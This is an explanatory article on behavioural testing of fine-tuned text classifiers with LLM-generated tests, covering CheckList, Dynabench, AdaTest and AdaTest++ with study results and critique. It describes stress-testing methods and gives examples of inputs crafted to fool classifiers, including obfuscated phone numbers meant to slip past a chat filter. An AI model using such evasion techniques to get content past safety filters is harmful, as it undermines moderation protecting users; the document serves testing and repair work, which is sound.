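# Using large language models to find weaknesses in smaller NLP models

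## Testing a text classifier by its behaviour

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Behavioural testing is a way to find where a classifier goes wrong. A tester picks one ability, such as handling negation, writes inputs that exercise it, states the right output for each, and counts how often the classifier's output differs. At first people did all of this by hand. Since AdaTest, a system from 2022, researchers have given parts of the work to large language models (LLMs), which can suggest abilities to test, write the inputs, or do both. In this setup, the classifier is called the target model and the LLM is called the generator.

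Most target models are small. To build one, a developer takes an encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and adds an output layer that produces one score per label. The developer then fine-tunes the whole model by training it on labelled examples of a single task.

### Why small classifiers are still in use

An LLM can do the same job from a written instruction, with no training, but people still fine-tune encoders, mostly because they are cheaper. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two LLMs that newer ones have since overtaken. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of texts given a label that should have it) with recall (the share of texts that should have a label that get it). On IMDB,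 a set of long film reviews, the best LLM setting scored 96.5% and the best encoder 94.8%. On SST-2, which contains single sentences and phrases from film reviews, the best encoder and the best LLM tied at 94.4%. On news topics, the encoder scored 94.6% and the LLM 91.4%. Classifying a million IMDB reviews cost between $12 and $33 with the encoders and between $843 and $2,120 with the LLMs, at January 2026 prices.

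The argument for the encoders' speed is weaker than presented in the paper's abstract. On the short SST-2 texts, the encoders' median response times were 98 to 147 milliseconds, compared with 326 to 1,394 for the LLMs. But on the long IMDB reviews, GPT-4o, at 345 milliseconds, was faster than both BERT and RoBERTa, which ran on two virtual processor cores each.

Volume makes the price difference matter. Users of the game platform Roblox (2025) write 6.1 billion chat messages on an average day, and the company screens them for personal information with a fine-tuned encoder, XLM-RoBERTa-Large. Traffic peaks above 200,000 queries a second, and nine in ten answers arrive within 100 milliseconds. At the lowest LLM price that Valdes Gonzalez measured on SST-2, $192 per million, a day of that traffic would cost about $1.2 million. At the price of his cheapest encoder it would cost about $32,000.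 (Roblox's real bill will be different, since its model is larger and runs on graphics processors.)

Some developers combine a small classifier with an LLM. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a RoBERTa-based classifier sorts survey answers into topics, and only the answers on which its confidence is below 0.5 are passed to GPT-3.5, an old LLM. F1 rose to 97.5%, at 4.4% of the cost of running GPT-3.5 on everything. The small model's confident mistakes never reach the LLM, so somebody still has to find them.

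### What held-out accuracy leaves out

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out data, which are labelled examples set aside before training. These examples come from the same source as the training data, so whatever is rare or missing in one is rare or missing in the other. The score can depend heavily on the test set. Roblox's classifier reached an F1 of 94% on the company's own English chat data but 45% on a public dataset that labels personal details regardless of the surrounding conversation. On the page for the classifier's successor, Roblox reports that the first version scored 63% on a refreshed internal set. That result doesn't cleanly measure how much the classifier declined over time, because Roblox gave it only one speaker's messages from each conversation.

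Averaging can also hide consistent failures on rare constructions. If one sentence in two hundred contains a certain construction and the classifier gets every one of them wrong, accuracy drops by only half a percentage point, which is easy to miss in the total.

Breaking accuracy down by subgroup can still miss weaknesses. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) examined a BERT and a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SST-2, with accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8%. About 18% of the validation examples contain some form of negation, and on those the models scored 91.5% and 93.9%, close to their overall accuracies. But on sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great," BERT failed 74.0% of the time and RoBERTa 30.2%. The change of subject from films to airlines does not explain these failures, because on plain airline sentences with a strong adjective,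 such as "That cabin crew is extraordinary," the same models failed 0.0% and 0.2% of the time.

### CheckList

Those sentences came from CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper. They took the idea from software engineering, where testers check a program's outputs against its inputs without looking at the code. CheckList also treats the model as a black box, so it works on a commercial service as well as on a model whose weights the tester has.

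The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities (broad language skills that most tasks require) and whose columns are three kinds of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten capabilities: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms and antonyms), robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities, fairness, order in time, negation, coreference, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic.

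A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs that the tester has labelled in advance. For example, a sentiment classifier must label "I didn't love the food." as negative.

An invariance test needs no labels. The tester changes a detail in existing text that should not affect the output, then checks that the output stays the same. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped the place names in tweets to airlines, Google's sentiment service changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases. They counted only changes where the predicted probability also moved by more than 0.1.

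A directional expectation test also compares the output before and after an edit, but the tester predicts which way the output should move. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment score more positive. After such additions, the Google service's score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

Invariance and directional tests run on unlabelled text, which saves the work of annotation. However, they check only whether a model's predictions are consistent, so a model that returned "negative" for every input would pass every invariance test.

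CheckList generates many inputs from one idea by using templates, which are sentences with slots. The template for negated praise is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." Suppose the first slot can hold "didn't" or "can't say I", the second "love" or "like", and the third "food", "flight" or "service". This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 instances, from "I didn't love the food." to "I can't say I like the service." The expected label for all twelve is negative. The failure rate is the number of wrong outputs divided by the number of valid instances, so nine wrong outputs would give a rate of 75%. Using their full word lists, Ribeiro and colleagues measured a failure rate of 76.4% for Google's service in November 2019. The instances are nearly identical, so even a thousand of them test only one construction. Their variety does help show which wordings a model fails on. A model may handle "didn't" but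 fail on "can't say I", and three or four handwritten sentences could easily miss that.

Filling the slots already involved a language model, though a modest one. The tester can leave a gap in a template, use RoBERTa to generate words for it, and sort them into positive, negative and neutral lists. The sorting is often necessary because some words change the expected label. *CheckList*, the public code for the method (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of replacing "good" in "This is a good movie." with "great", "horror", "bad", "terrible" or "cult". At least two of these would reverse the label.

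Expected labels can go wrong in other ways too. BERT failed 98.4% of a test on neutral sentences with a negation ("This aircraft is not private."), but its training data had only positive and negative labels. The researchers counted a prediction as neutral when the probability of positive was between one third and two thirds. There is little reason to expect probabilities in that range from a model trained without neutral examples, so the failure rate is hardly any evidence of how BERT handles negation. In the paper's table of sentiment tests, "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." has the expected label negative, which must be a mistake. The mistake is probably only in the printed table, since BERT and RoBERTa failed that test just 3.6% and 3.0% of the time, and their failure rates would have been far higher if the labels had been wrong throughout.

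### What it costs in human work

Ribeiro and colleagues ran two user studies. In the first, the team behind Microsoft's commercial sentiment service spent about five hours using the method. The team came up with roughly 30 test types and implemented about 20 of them, with coding help from the researchers. It found many bugs it hadn't known about, even though the product had already been through many rounds of testing and repair.

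The second study is more informative because it separates the parts of the method. Eighteen people with at least intermediate experience in NLP had two hours, including instructions, to test a BERT model that decides whether two questions on Quora are duplicates. Six got no guidance, six got the list of capabilities, and six got the list and the template tools. The participants rated the severity of what they found from 1 to 5.

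| Average per participant | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test types written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Instances per test type | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs of severity 3 or more | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Nearly all of the increase in bugs found came with the list. Adding templates multiplied the number of instances by about forty but added only 0.7 bugs, which is within the reported spread. I would not rely on the exact values, because each group had six people and they graded their own bugs, although another person who regraded the bugs got nearly the same totals.

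Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, give a better idea of how long it takes to write the tests. They applied CheckList to a detector of offensive content at Microsoft, a fine-tuned encoder with an F1 of 79.9% on its regular test set. Five annotators with a good knowledge of NLP each wrote a set of 18 to 25 templates from the same written guidelines. They wrote five to seven templates an hour, and a whole set took between half a working day and two days. The annotators said that starting from nothing was hard, because they had to invent the word lists as well as the sentences and could not tell which templates were good without immediate feedback from the model.

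The detector's average failure rate was 20% on one annotator's templates and 38% on another's, with the other three annotators' in between. The failure rate therefore depends as much on the templates as on the model, and comparing two models makes sense only on the same templates.

Bhatt and colleagues retrained the detector with part of the first annotator's instances added to its training data. Failures fell from 38% to 4% on the instances held back from that set, and by 7 to 23 percentage points on the four sets by other people. The improvement on other people's sets suggests that the original failures were not just accidents of one person's phrasing. Because the templates produced only offensive content, a detector that simply flagged more text could also have improved. But precision on the regular test set went from 79.8% to 80.2%, which is evidence against indiscriminate flagging, at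 least on ordinary text. F1 on that set barely changed (79.9% to 79.8%), so the weakness and its repair could not be detected from the regular test results.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a web platform of the same name that uses crowds instead of templates. People write inputs one at a time, looking for ones that a target model gets wrong but another person would get right, and other people verify the results. Developers then retrain the model and a new round begins. Verified errors made up 35.0% of nearly 20,000 sentiment examples and 43.9% of about 41,000 hate speech examples. Because the writers were trying to fool the model, these percentages don't estimate its error rate on everyday text. In the sentiment task, writers produced more varied sentences when they could edit a sentence from a real review than when they started from scratch.

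Collecting examples this way costs roughly a dollar each, judging by an earlier dataset collected by the same method, compared with 50 to 64 cents for two conventional datasets. Kiela and colleagues expect the cost to rise as models improve, because more attempts will fail. The method produces individual errors, and someone still has to work out which ones belong together.

### Four jobs

Behavioural testing involves four jobs. The first is to name a test type, a category of tests that probes one behaviour, such as negated praise. The second is to write the instances, and the third is to give each one an expected label. The fourth is to check validity, which means confirming that the label is right and that the sentence belongs to the test type. The systems that came after CheckList differ mainly in who does each job.

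With CheckList, a person names the types of test, prompted by the list of capabilities, and a template and its word lists generate the instances. The person sets the expected label once for the whole template. This saves a lot of work and makes checking quick, as long as the tester reads through the word lists, but one bad decision spoils hundreds of tests. On Dynabench, the writers supply both the sentence and its label, other people check them, and often nobody names a test type.

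Roblox already splits the work between people and LLMs. Its moderators tried ways to get personal information past the filter, and LLMs produced variations on them. For example, "Bella my phone number is 346" became "Bella my numb3r is actually threefour6". The company added the examples the classifier missed to the training data. Each variation has the same expected label as the moderator's original, which is safe only if the rewriting preserves the meaning.

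After their study, Bhatt and colleagues recommended a similar division of labour. They argued that people find it easier to judge a test than to write one from scratch, so software should generate templates from a few seed examples and humans should do the verifying and labelling.

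## AdaTest: a language model suggests tests and a person selects them

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, introduced AdaTest, a tool that divides the work much as Bhatt and colleagues had recommended. GPT-3, the generator, writes the tests. The tester reads them, keeps the valid ones and decides where they belong. AdaTest's tests take the same form as CheckList's, and they don't have to specify the exact output. For "I am a racial minority", testers can require that the output is not "negative" without deciding whether the sentiment is neutral or positive. The same format works for models that produce text. One test requires that an English-to-Portuguese translation of a phrase about a cake's icing does not contain "cereja", the Portuguese for "cherry".

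AdaTest has two loops. In the testing loop, the tester and GPT-3 look for failures of the target model. In the debugging loop, the tester fine-tunes the target model on the tests, then returns to the testing loop to find out what the fine-tuning changed.

### The testing loop

AdaTest stores tests in a tree of topics that works like the folders on a computer. A topic is a test type or a group of related ones. For example, the topic /Negation/Negated positive holds criticism that contains words of praise, such as "I wanted to love this, but I didn't". The tester opens one topic at a time, and a round goes like this:

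1. AdaTest picks seven tests from the open topic and puts them into a prompt as a list.
2. GPT-3 continues the list with one new item. AdaTest repeats the request until it has between 25 and 150 proposals.
3. The target model processes every proposal, and AdaTest turns each output into a failure score. If the requirement is "not positive", the score can be the model's confidence in "positive".
4. AdaTest sorts the proposals by score, and the tester usually reads only the first few.
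5. The tester adds the valid ones to the topic or files them in a subtopic, and ignores the rest. The next prompt can draw on the additions.

One participant in Ribeiro and Lundberg's experiments used this loop to test Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifier. The run started from "This is not good", which passed clearly because the classifier's confidence in "positive" was 0. The participant then accepted the suggestion "I didn't think the pizza was any good", which scored 0.28. This also passed, but it was closer to failing, so AdaTest was more likely to include it in the next prompt. "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good" followed at 0.6, and then "I didn't think the eggs were very good" at 0.94, a clear failure. It seems unlikely that anyone would have come up with the last sentence by thinking about negation in general. The participant only had to recognise that each sentence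 was negative.

The search for stronger failures depends on which seven tests go into the prompt. AdaTest chooses them one at a time, each time taking the test with the highest product of several factors. Membership of the open topic counts most, followed by the failure score. AdaTest adds random noise to the scores so that the selection varies among tests with similar scores. It also penalises tests at random, with a probability of 25%, so that one very strong early failure isn't the first choice for every prompt. AdaTest further penalises tests that resemble one already in the prompt, using RoBERTa to measure the resemblance. Finally, it reverses the order to put the strongest failure last, because the end of a prompt has the most influence on what GPT-3 writes next.

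Ribeiro and Lundberg found that prompts containing only a list of examples worked better than prompts with instructions. Seven examples steered GPT-3 well enough without restricting it to one pattern, and asking for one item at a time avoided long lists that drifted towards a single subject. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and these findings may not carry over to newer models, which are much better at following written instructions. When a topic has no tests yet, AdaTest borrows tests from neighbouring topics, labels them with their place in the tree, and has GPT-3 write a test for the empty topic's label.

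Sorting by failure score helps the tester find failures with less reading, but it also moves invalid tests to the top. Suppose GPT-3 returns 100 proposals for negated praise, of which 80 are negative and 20 are positive, and the classifier is right 90% of the time on both kinds. It will wrongly label 8 of the 80 as positive and correctly label 18 of the 20 as positive. The 26 proposals with the highest scores then consist of 8 failures and 18 invalid tests. This ratio gets worse as the target model gets more accurate. In a screenshot of AdaTest, the suggestion directly below a valid high-scoring one also has a high score, but it is invalid because its text is positive.

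The loop can find failures even when the first tests reveal none. Ribeiro and Lundberg filled a topic called /Sensitive with CheckList tests that had revealed no failures of this kind in commercial classifiers. The first round of suggestions included "I am a racial minority", which Microsoft's classifier labelled negative. It also included "I am tired of being silenced", which the tester rejected because it is negative. Within a few rounds, the topic had subtopics on immigration, homelessness, disability and survivors of illness, with failures such as "I am hard of hearing".

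When Ribeiro and Lundberg ran the same tree on Google's classifier, most of the topics revealed failures immediately. The immigration topic revealed none until one more round of suggestions produced "I am an immigrant myself", which the classifier labelled negative. Amazon's classifier passed the enlarged topic, but another single round of suggestions found new failures. Passing tests that were collected against another model is therefore weak evidence that a model handles the topic. Such a tree is also a poor basis for ranking models, since it contains the sentences that the first model handled worst.

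### How much faster testers found failures

To compare AdaTest with CheckList, Ribeiro and Lundberg recruited ten people with a background in machine learning and NLP. The participants tested Microsoft's sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an older language model, used for autocomplete. Each model had two topics, and each participant worked on every topic once with each tool, in random order. They had eight minutes each time and started from four tests that the model passed. CheckList had a matching web interface with live scores, to keep interface differences from affecting the result. Ribeiro and Lundberg did not count invalid tests or near-duplicates.

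The second study had 24 participants in the United States, none with a background in programming or data science. Half described themselves as progressive and half as conservative. They tested Perspective, a commercial model that detects toxic comments, by looking for acceptable political statements that it flagged as toxic. For each topic, they spent five minutes with an interface like Dynabench's, which updated the model's prediction at every keystroke, then ten minutes with AdaTest.

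Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs*, a blog post about the research, gives the average number of failures found per minute:

| Target model and topic | Comparison tool | AdaTest |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, clear praise | 0.3 (CheckList) | 2 |
| Sentiment, negated praise | 0.2 (CheckList) | 1 |
| Autocomplete, stereotypes of Muslims | 0.1 (CheckList) | 0.6 |
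| Autocomplete, stereotypes of African Americans | 0.2 (CheckList) | 1.1 |
| Toxicity, political opinions | 0.15 (like Dynabench) | 1.5 |

The experts were therefore about five times faster with AdaTest. Across all 80 sessions, a participant found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one case, and the difference was a single test.

Eight minutes is a short time to use CheckList, though. At the pace of the annotators in Bhatt's study, a tester would finish less than one template per session. Removing near-duplicates makes the count fairer, but it probably removes most of the sentences a template produces. The comparison also counts failing sentences, and ten of them can have the same cause, so five times as many failures need not mean five times as many weaknesses.

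The failing sentences are better evidence that AdaTest found something CheckList had missed. In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the same classifier on the same two sentiment topics and measured failure rates of 4% and 0%, but the participants found many failures in these topics. The classifier got "I really liked this place" right but labelled "I really like this place" neutral. It recognised "I will not be coming back" as negative, but switched to positive when the writer added "I am sure I can find a better place". A template finds failures like these only if its author happens to include the exact wording that triggers them.

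In the second study, participants used the tools in a fixed order, and five minutes of practice on a model should make anyone better at fooling it. Practice could therefore account for part of the tenfold gain. From participants' improvement between their first and second topics with the Dynabench-like interface, Ribeiro and Lundberg estimated that practice raised the rate by a factor of 2.5 at most. Dividing the tenfold gain by 2.5 leaves a factor of four. The estimate of 2.5 probably overstates the effect, because by the second topic participants had also spent ten minutes with AdaTest. The low starting rate is a bigger reason for caution about the tenfold figure. At 0.15 failures a minute, the average participant found less than one failure in a five-minute session, and a ratio with such a small denominator is unstable.

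The participants wrote or chose statements for both political sides, imagining for the opposing side what its supporters would find appropriate to post. Six other people then judged whether they could see themselves posting the statements for their own side. They approved statements by testers from their own side about twice as often as statements by testers who were role-playing. Six judges is a small sample, but the result matters for the whole method because AdaTest relies on the tester to recognise a valid test, and these testers were much worse at that when the test was meant to come from a group they did not belong to.

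In a smaller trial, a bilingual speaker with no technical background tested two commercial systems that aren't text classifiers, looking for wrong genders in a translation system and for errors in a system that finds people's names in text. The speaker spent 20 minutes on each task, divided between AdaTest and the Dynabench-like interface. The speaker found 32 translation failures with AdaTest and 4 without, and 16 name failures with AdaTest and none without. The unaided translation attempts combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about relatives and their jobs, while the failures found with AdaTest covered 30 subjects and 27 predicates. With one person this is only an illustration, but it fits the idea that GPT-3's main contribution is variety.

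### The debugging loop and the shortcuts it creates

The tests that a tester has accepted are labelled examples, so they can serve as training data. Once the target model has trained on them, they are no longer useful for checking it, because it might pass only because it has learned those sentences. The tester therefore needs new tests, and the language model's suggestions again reduce the work of writing them.

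Ribeiro and Lundberg demonstrate the loop on a RoBERTa-Large sentiment model that labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative. They fine-tuned it on the failures, and it then passed those tests. But in a new round of testing, it labelled almost every statement about immigration as neutral, including "I am against all deportations" and "I oppose the Muslim ban", which they expected it to label as negative.

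The first round of training data made this possible because its examples fit two rules equally well, that neutral statements about immigration are neutral and that all statements about immigration are neutral. The second rule is easier to learn. A rule like this, which gives the right answers on the training examples for the wrong reason, is called a shortcut. The original training data can't be expected to correct it, because film reviews presumably contain few opinions about immigration policy. The second round of testing supplied the counterexamples needed to correct it. After fine-tuning on the data from both rounds, the model handled negative and neutral statements correctly.

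The correct label depends on what the classifier is for. Microsoft notes that the statements against deportations and the ban are negative if the task is to detect whether somebody is for or against something. If the classifier is meant to measure the writer's mood, a tester could reasonably choose another label, and the loop would then train the model to give that label instead.

Another example is RoBERTa-Large fine-tuned to detect duplicate questions on Quora. The model often failed to detect that "How do I become more patient" and "How do I become less irritable" ask for the same thing. After training on pairs like this, it also labeled pairs as duplicates when they put "more" in front of both a word and its opposite, or when they were unrelated, such as "more British" and "less American". None of the test types in the existing CheckList suite covered exactly these mistakes, so a tester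 who stopped after one round and checked the result against that suite could have missed them.

Independent research supports the diagnosis. In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) fine-tuned models on behavioural test suites for three tasks but held out certain test types. The models improved much on the types they had trained on, but could get worse on the held-out types and on ordinary data. Some learned degenerate solutions that passed the tests but ruined their accuracy on everything else. Mixing the original training data with the tests prevented this and raised scores on the held-out types. Ribeiro and Lundberg also used such a mixture, in equal parts, so mixing alone did not prevent the shortcuts that remain in their examples.

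### Whether the repairs cause new failures

Ribeiro and Lundberg's experiments support a weaker claim than the one in their abstract, which is that AdaTest "helps users effectively fix bugs without adding new bugs". *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, a 2024 survey, repeats the abstract's claim without qualification.

Ribeiro and Lundberg used two RoBERTa-Large models, one for detecting duplicate questions and one for classifying sentiment with three labels. They counted a CheckList test type as failed if the model got more than 20% of its instances wrong. The first model failed 22 of 53 types and the second failed 11 of 39. For each model, they chose six types with high failure rates and tried two ways to repair them. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on 50 instances from the CheckList templates (using up to 500 gave similar results). In the second, they started from five examples and repeated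 AdaTest's debugging loop until new failures became hard to find. The loop took about three rounds per type for duplicate questions and four for sentiment, and produced an average of 42 and 56 tests per type, respectively.

AdaTest's repairs nearly always fixed the targeted types and some others, without breaking any. Training the duplicate-question model on all six types fixed 11 types and broke none. The template data often broke other types, and so did the data from AdaTest's first round alone. This suggests that the repeated rounds mattered more than the variety of GPT-3's sentences. Thousands of labelled examples from Polyjuice, which automatically alters existing sentences, fixed two types and broke one.

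A type counts as "broken" only if its failure rate crosses the 20% line, so a rise from 2% to 18% would not register. Ribeiro and Lundberg say that other thresholds, such as 10%, did not change how the methods compared, but any threshold leaves room for damage below it. They also measured accuracy on four datasets, after training on all six types:

| Accuracy, % | Before | CheckList data | AdaTest data |
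|---|---|---|---|
| Quora duplicates, validation set | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| PAWS (duplicates, outside data) | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Film-review sentiment, validation set | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| DynaSent (sentiment, outside data) | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

AdaTest's repairs lowered accuracy on the Quora validation set by 0.8 percentage points, about as much as the templates did. The error rate rose from 8.1% to 8.9%, or about one additional error for every ten the model already made. Ribeiro and Lundberg describe the effect on such in-domain data as "negligible or non-significant". The drop in sentiment accuracy was not significant, but the Quora drop was significant at the 1% level. Repairing eleven test types may well justify the additional errors.

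The gain in accuracy on PAWS, from 44.4% to 53.8%, doesn't show whether the repaired model learned to use word order or just answered "duplicate" less often. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words, such as flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York. Models trained on the Quora data tend to call such pairs duplicates. But most PAWS pairs are not duplicates, so a program that always answered "not duplicate" would score 68.7% on the pairs based on Quora questions and 55.8% on those based on Wikipedia, both higher than the repaired model's score. Any training that made the model answer "duplicate" less often would have raised its score, even if it learned nothing about word order. For comparison, when Zhang and colleagues added 12,000 PAWS pairs to BERT's training data, its accuracy on the Quora part rose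 from 33% to 85%.

The DynaSent result is easier to trust. The model gained five points on sentences from another source, with no significant loss on film reviews, which suggests that the sentiment repairs carried over to other text.

A year later, *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) applied a new method, CoDev, to six of the repaired Quora test types. AdaTest's users had stopped when failures became hard to find with that method, but CoDev soon revealed about five more kinds of failure in each type.

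Khani and Ribeiro also checked whether one repair undoes another. In the first case, one repair taught the model that a question stays the same when a word is replaced with "not" and its opposite, and a second taught it that adding a modifier changes the question. They trained one model on AdaTest's data for the first repair and another on the data for both, then labelled 50 new sentences from the first test type on which the two models disagreed. Adding the second repair had turned 24 right answers into wrong ones and 2 wrong answers into right ones. With another pair of repairs, 18 answers got worse and 18 got better. With CoDev's data, 7 answers got worse and 5 got better in the first case, and 9 got worse and 20 got better in the second. These counts are not failure rates, because the sample contains only disagreements, but they show that a repair made with AdaTest can damage an earlier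 one, which the count of broken test types had not revealed.

Ribeiro and Lundberg make a narrower and more reliable claim elsewhere in their paper than in the abstract. They write that AdaTest did not add bugs that degrade performance "on available measurements", and acknowledge that it may have added others. Microsoft likewise says that a few rounds greatly reduce the number of accidental bugs but don't guarantee that every shortcut is gone.

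### A development team's four hours

The most practical evidence comes from a team at a large software company that had spent three months building a classifier to detect tasks in emails and meeting notes, such as "I will run the experiment tomorrow". The team had collected and labelled data, looked for failures with CheckList, and generated more training data with GPT-3 to fix those failures.

After a five-minute demonstration, two members used the testing loop for an hour. They found kinds of failure they had never thought to test for, such as failures on tasks that follow a "while" clause ("While we wait for the manufacturer, let's build a slide deck"). They also found some they believed they had already fixed, such as false alarms on statements about waiting ("John will wait for the decision"). One of them then ran the debugging loop for about three hours, which again produced shortcuts.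 Once the model had learned to recognise "the experiment will be run next week" as a task, it also flagged "the event will be attended by the dean", and the next round corrected that.

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared the results on two new datasets from sources that the team had not used for training. The classifier's F1 on the first was 51.4% without generated data, 65.6% with the team's own GPT-3 data and 77.3% with the AdaTest data. On the second, the scores were 54.4%, 66.0% and 76.5%. Both sets of generated data came from the same language model, so AdaTest's gains of 11.7 and 10.5 points over the team's data can't come from a better one. They could partly come from experience, since the person using AdaTest had three months of knowledge about where this classifier went wrong. The team concluded that its earlier GPT-3 data had almost certainly taught the classifier shortcuts, which nobody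 had looked for.

### What the tester still has to supply

GPT-3 wrote nearly all of the tests, but the tester still had to judge whether each one was valid. A CheckList tester makes one such decision for a whole template, whereas an AdaTest tester has to check that the expected label, which the topic usually implies, fits each sentence. The number of tests to check is manageable. Repairing six test types took about 250 accepted tests for duplicate questions and 335 for sentiment, plus whatever the testers read and rejected.

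Giving this job to a language model as well would be riskier in the debugging loop, where a wrong label that goes unnoticed becomes training data. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, found that small classifiers trained on labels from an LLM had lower accuracy and F1 than those trained on reference labels, and that their results varied more between training runs. Filtering out uncertain labels and combining several models helped only partly, because an LLM's labelling errors aren't random and a classifier can learn them as if they were a pattern.

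People without technical training seem able to do the judging. Karumbaiah, Yin and Bharadwaj (2025), in *AIBAT*, gave 14 teachers a tool that divides the work similarly. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model grades short science answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Mistral, a newer generator than GPT-3, writes additional answers and variations on them, and the teacher agrees or disagrees with each grade. The teachers liked not having to invent the answers themselves. The study reports no failure rates, so it is evidence that teachers found the work useful, but not that they found many failures.

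The tester also supplies the first tests and the topics. AdaTest can suggest topics as well as tests, but Ribeiro and Lundberg warn that its suggestions are least accurate at the top of the tree, where topics are broad. Later researchers have also looked for starting examples by clustering existing data. In the AdaTest experiments, the experts received four tests and a topic, the non-experts received a political side to write for, and the repairs began with types of test that CheckList had already shown models to fail. The fivefold and tenfold gains therefore measure how much faster people find failures within a topic that someone else has chosen.

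AdaTest's first interface gave little help with that choice. According to *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), which introduced the successor AdaTest++, the original interface had no view of the whole tree and no separate place for topic suggestions. It also lacked a "Not sure" button for when the tester could not decide a test's right answer.

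## AdaTest++ and Weaver: deciding what to test

AdaTest's suggestions resemble the tests already in a topic, so they help most when the tester starts with a good topic. Someone testing a toxicity detector might start with racist insults, find failures, and keep testing racist insults for the rest of the session. More suggestions of the same kind are unlikely to help this person realize that misinformation can also spread toxicity. The experts who tried AdaTest did not face this problem, because Ribeiro and Lundberg had given them their topics.

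Two tools from 2023 build on AdaTest to help testers decide what to test. AdaTest++ lets the tester ask the generator in plain words for a particular kind of test. Weaver uses the generator to list subjects related to the task before anyone writes a test, and the tester picks the ones worth testing.

### Asking for a kind of test

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* presents AdaTest++, an extension of AdaTest developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, including one of AdaTest's two creators. It adds a box for free-form requests to the generator, which is again GPT-3. A tester can type "Write sentences about friendship" and get suggestions. In AdaTest, the tester can steer GPT-3 only with examples, without knowing which feature of the examples it will copy. Seven sentences about immigrants at work could lead to more sentences about immigrants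 or to more sentences about work. With a request, the tester can state the intention explicitly and doesn't have to write the first tests of a new topic by hand. AdaTest's original suggestions are still available.

AdaTest++ also keeps the whole tree of topics on screen, with the number of passing tests in green and the number of failing tests in red. The tester can see which topics have few tests and where the failures are, and can drag a test from one topic to another. However, the tree contains only topics that somebody has created, so it doesn't show which subjects nobody has thought of.

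The third addition is the "Not sure" label, which moves a test to a separate folder. People's understanding of a category often changes while they are labelling, so their early decisions can contradict later ones. Putting doubtful tests aside lets the tester judge them together, by the same standard.

### Five prompt templates from six experts

Writing a good request takes skill, so the researchers watched six experts use an early version of the tool. All six had studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years. In sessions of about an hour, the experts looked for failures in a sentiment classifier while thinking aloud. They spent 20 minutes searching from scratch and another 20 building on known failures.

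The experts used what they already knew about language models and the task. One recalled research showing that models have trouble with negation, and another asked GPT-3 for a list of controversial topics from Reddit. They also generalised from the failures they found. When the classifier labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, one expert guessed that it would misjudge any sentence that starts with good news and ends with bad news. Another reached a similar conclusion from "They give their best effort, but they are always late".

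The researchers turned these strategies into five prompt templates, which testers choose from a menu and edit:

| What the tester requests | What it is useful for |
|---|---|
| A test with a certain style or expected output that mentions a certain feature | Covering a known category, such as stereotypes about religion |
| A test that contains a certain phrase and has a certain style, with an example | Following up a single failure, or asking for something that is easier to show than to describe |
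| A test that follows a sentence pattern, with an example | Checking a guess about which wording causes failures |
| Tests similar to the ones selected | Exploring some of the failures in a topic with AdaTest's original mechanism |
| A list of the types of test in a domain | Finding new topics |

*Supporting Human-LLM collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, 2023), the lead author's summary of the research, applies the sentence-pattern template to film reviews. The tester gives GPT-3 the pattern "the movie was as {positive adjective} as {something unpleasant or boring}" and the example "the movie was as thrilling as watching paint dry". GPT-3 might respond with "the movie was as gripping as a tax return", which should be labelled negative. This resembles a CheckList template, except that the tester describes what goes in each slot without having to list the words. The tester still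 has to read the results, because the negative label would be wrong if GPT-3 wrote "as thrilling as a rollercoaster".

Only the last of the five templates prompts GPT-3 to name types of test. To use the others, the tester must already have some idea of what to look for.

### What six practitioners found in half an hour

The researchers then gave the finished tool to six people from a large technology company, including software engineers and project managers. Each had 20 minutes of instruction and 30 minutes to work alone.

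Three of them looked for identity-related bias in Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifier. They started with 13 topics from earlier research on bias, such as age, ability and body type, and some of the topics already contained tests. The other three tested a question-answering bot that ran on GPT-3, so GPT-3 was both the generator and the target model. They had two examples of failures but no topics, so only they had to decide from scratch what to test.

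| Average per person in 30 minutes | Sentiment classifier | Question-answering bot |
|---|---|---|
| Failing tests saved | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Passing tests saved | 24 | 21.3 |
| Tests marked "Not sure" | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Topics created | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Failures the person wrote | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Failures from AdaTest's original suggestions | 11.6 | 5 |
| Failures from the prompt templates | 10.1 | 7.3 |

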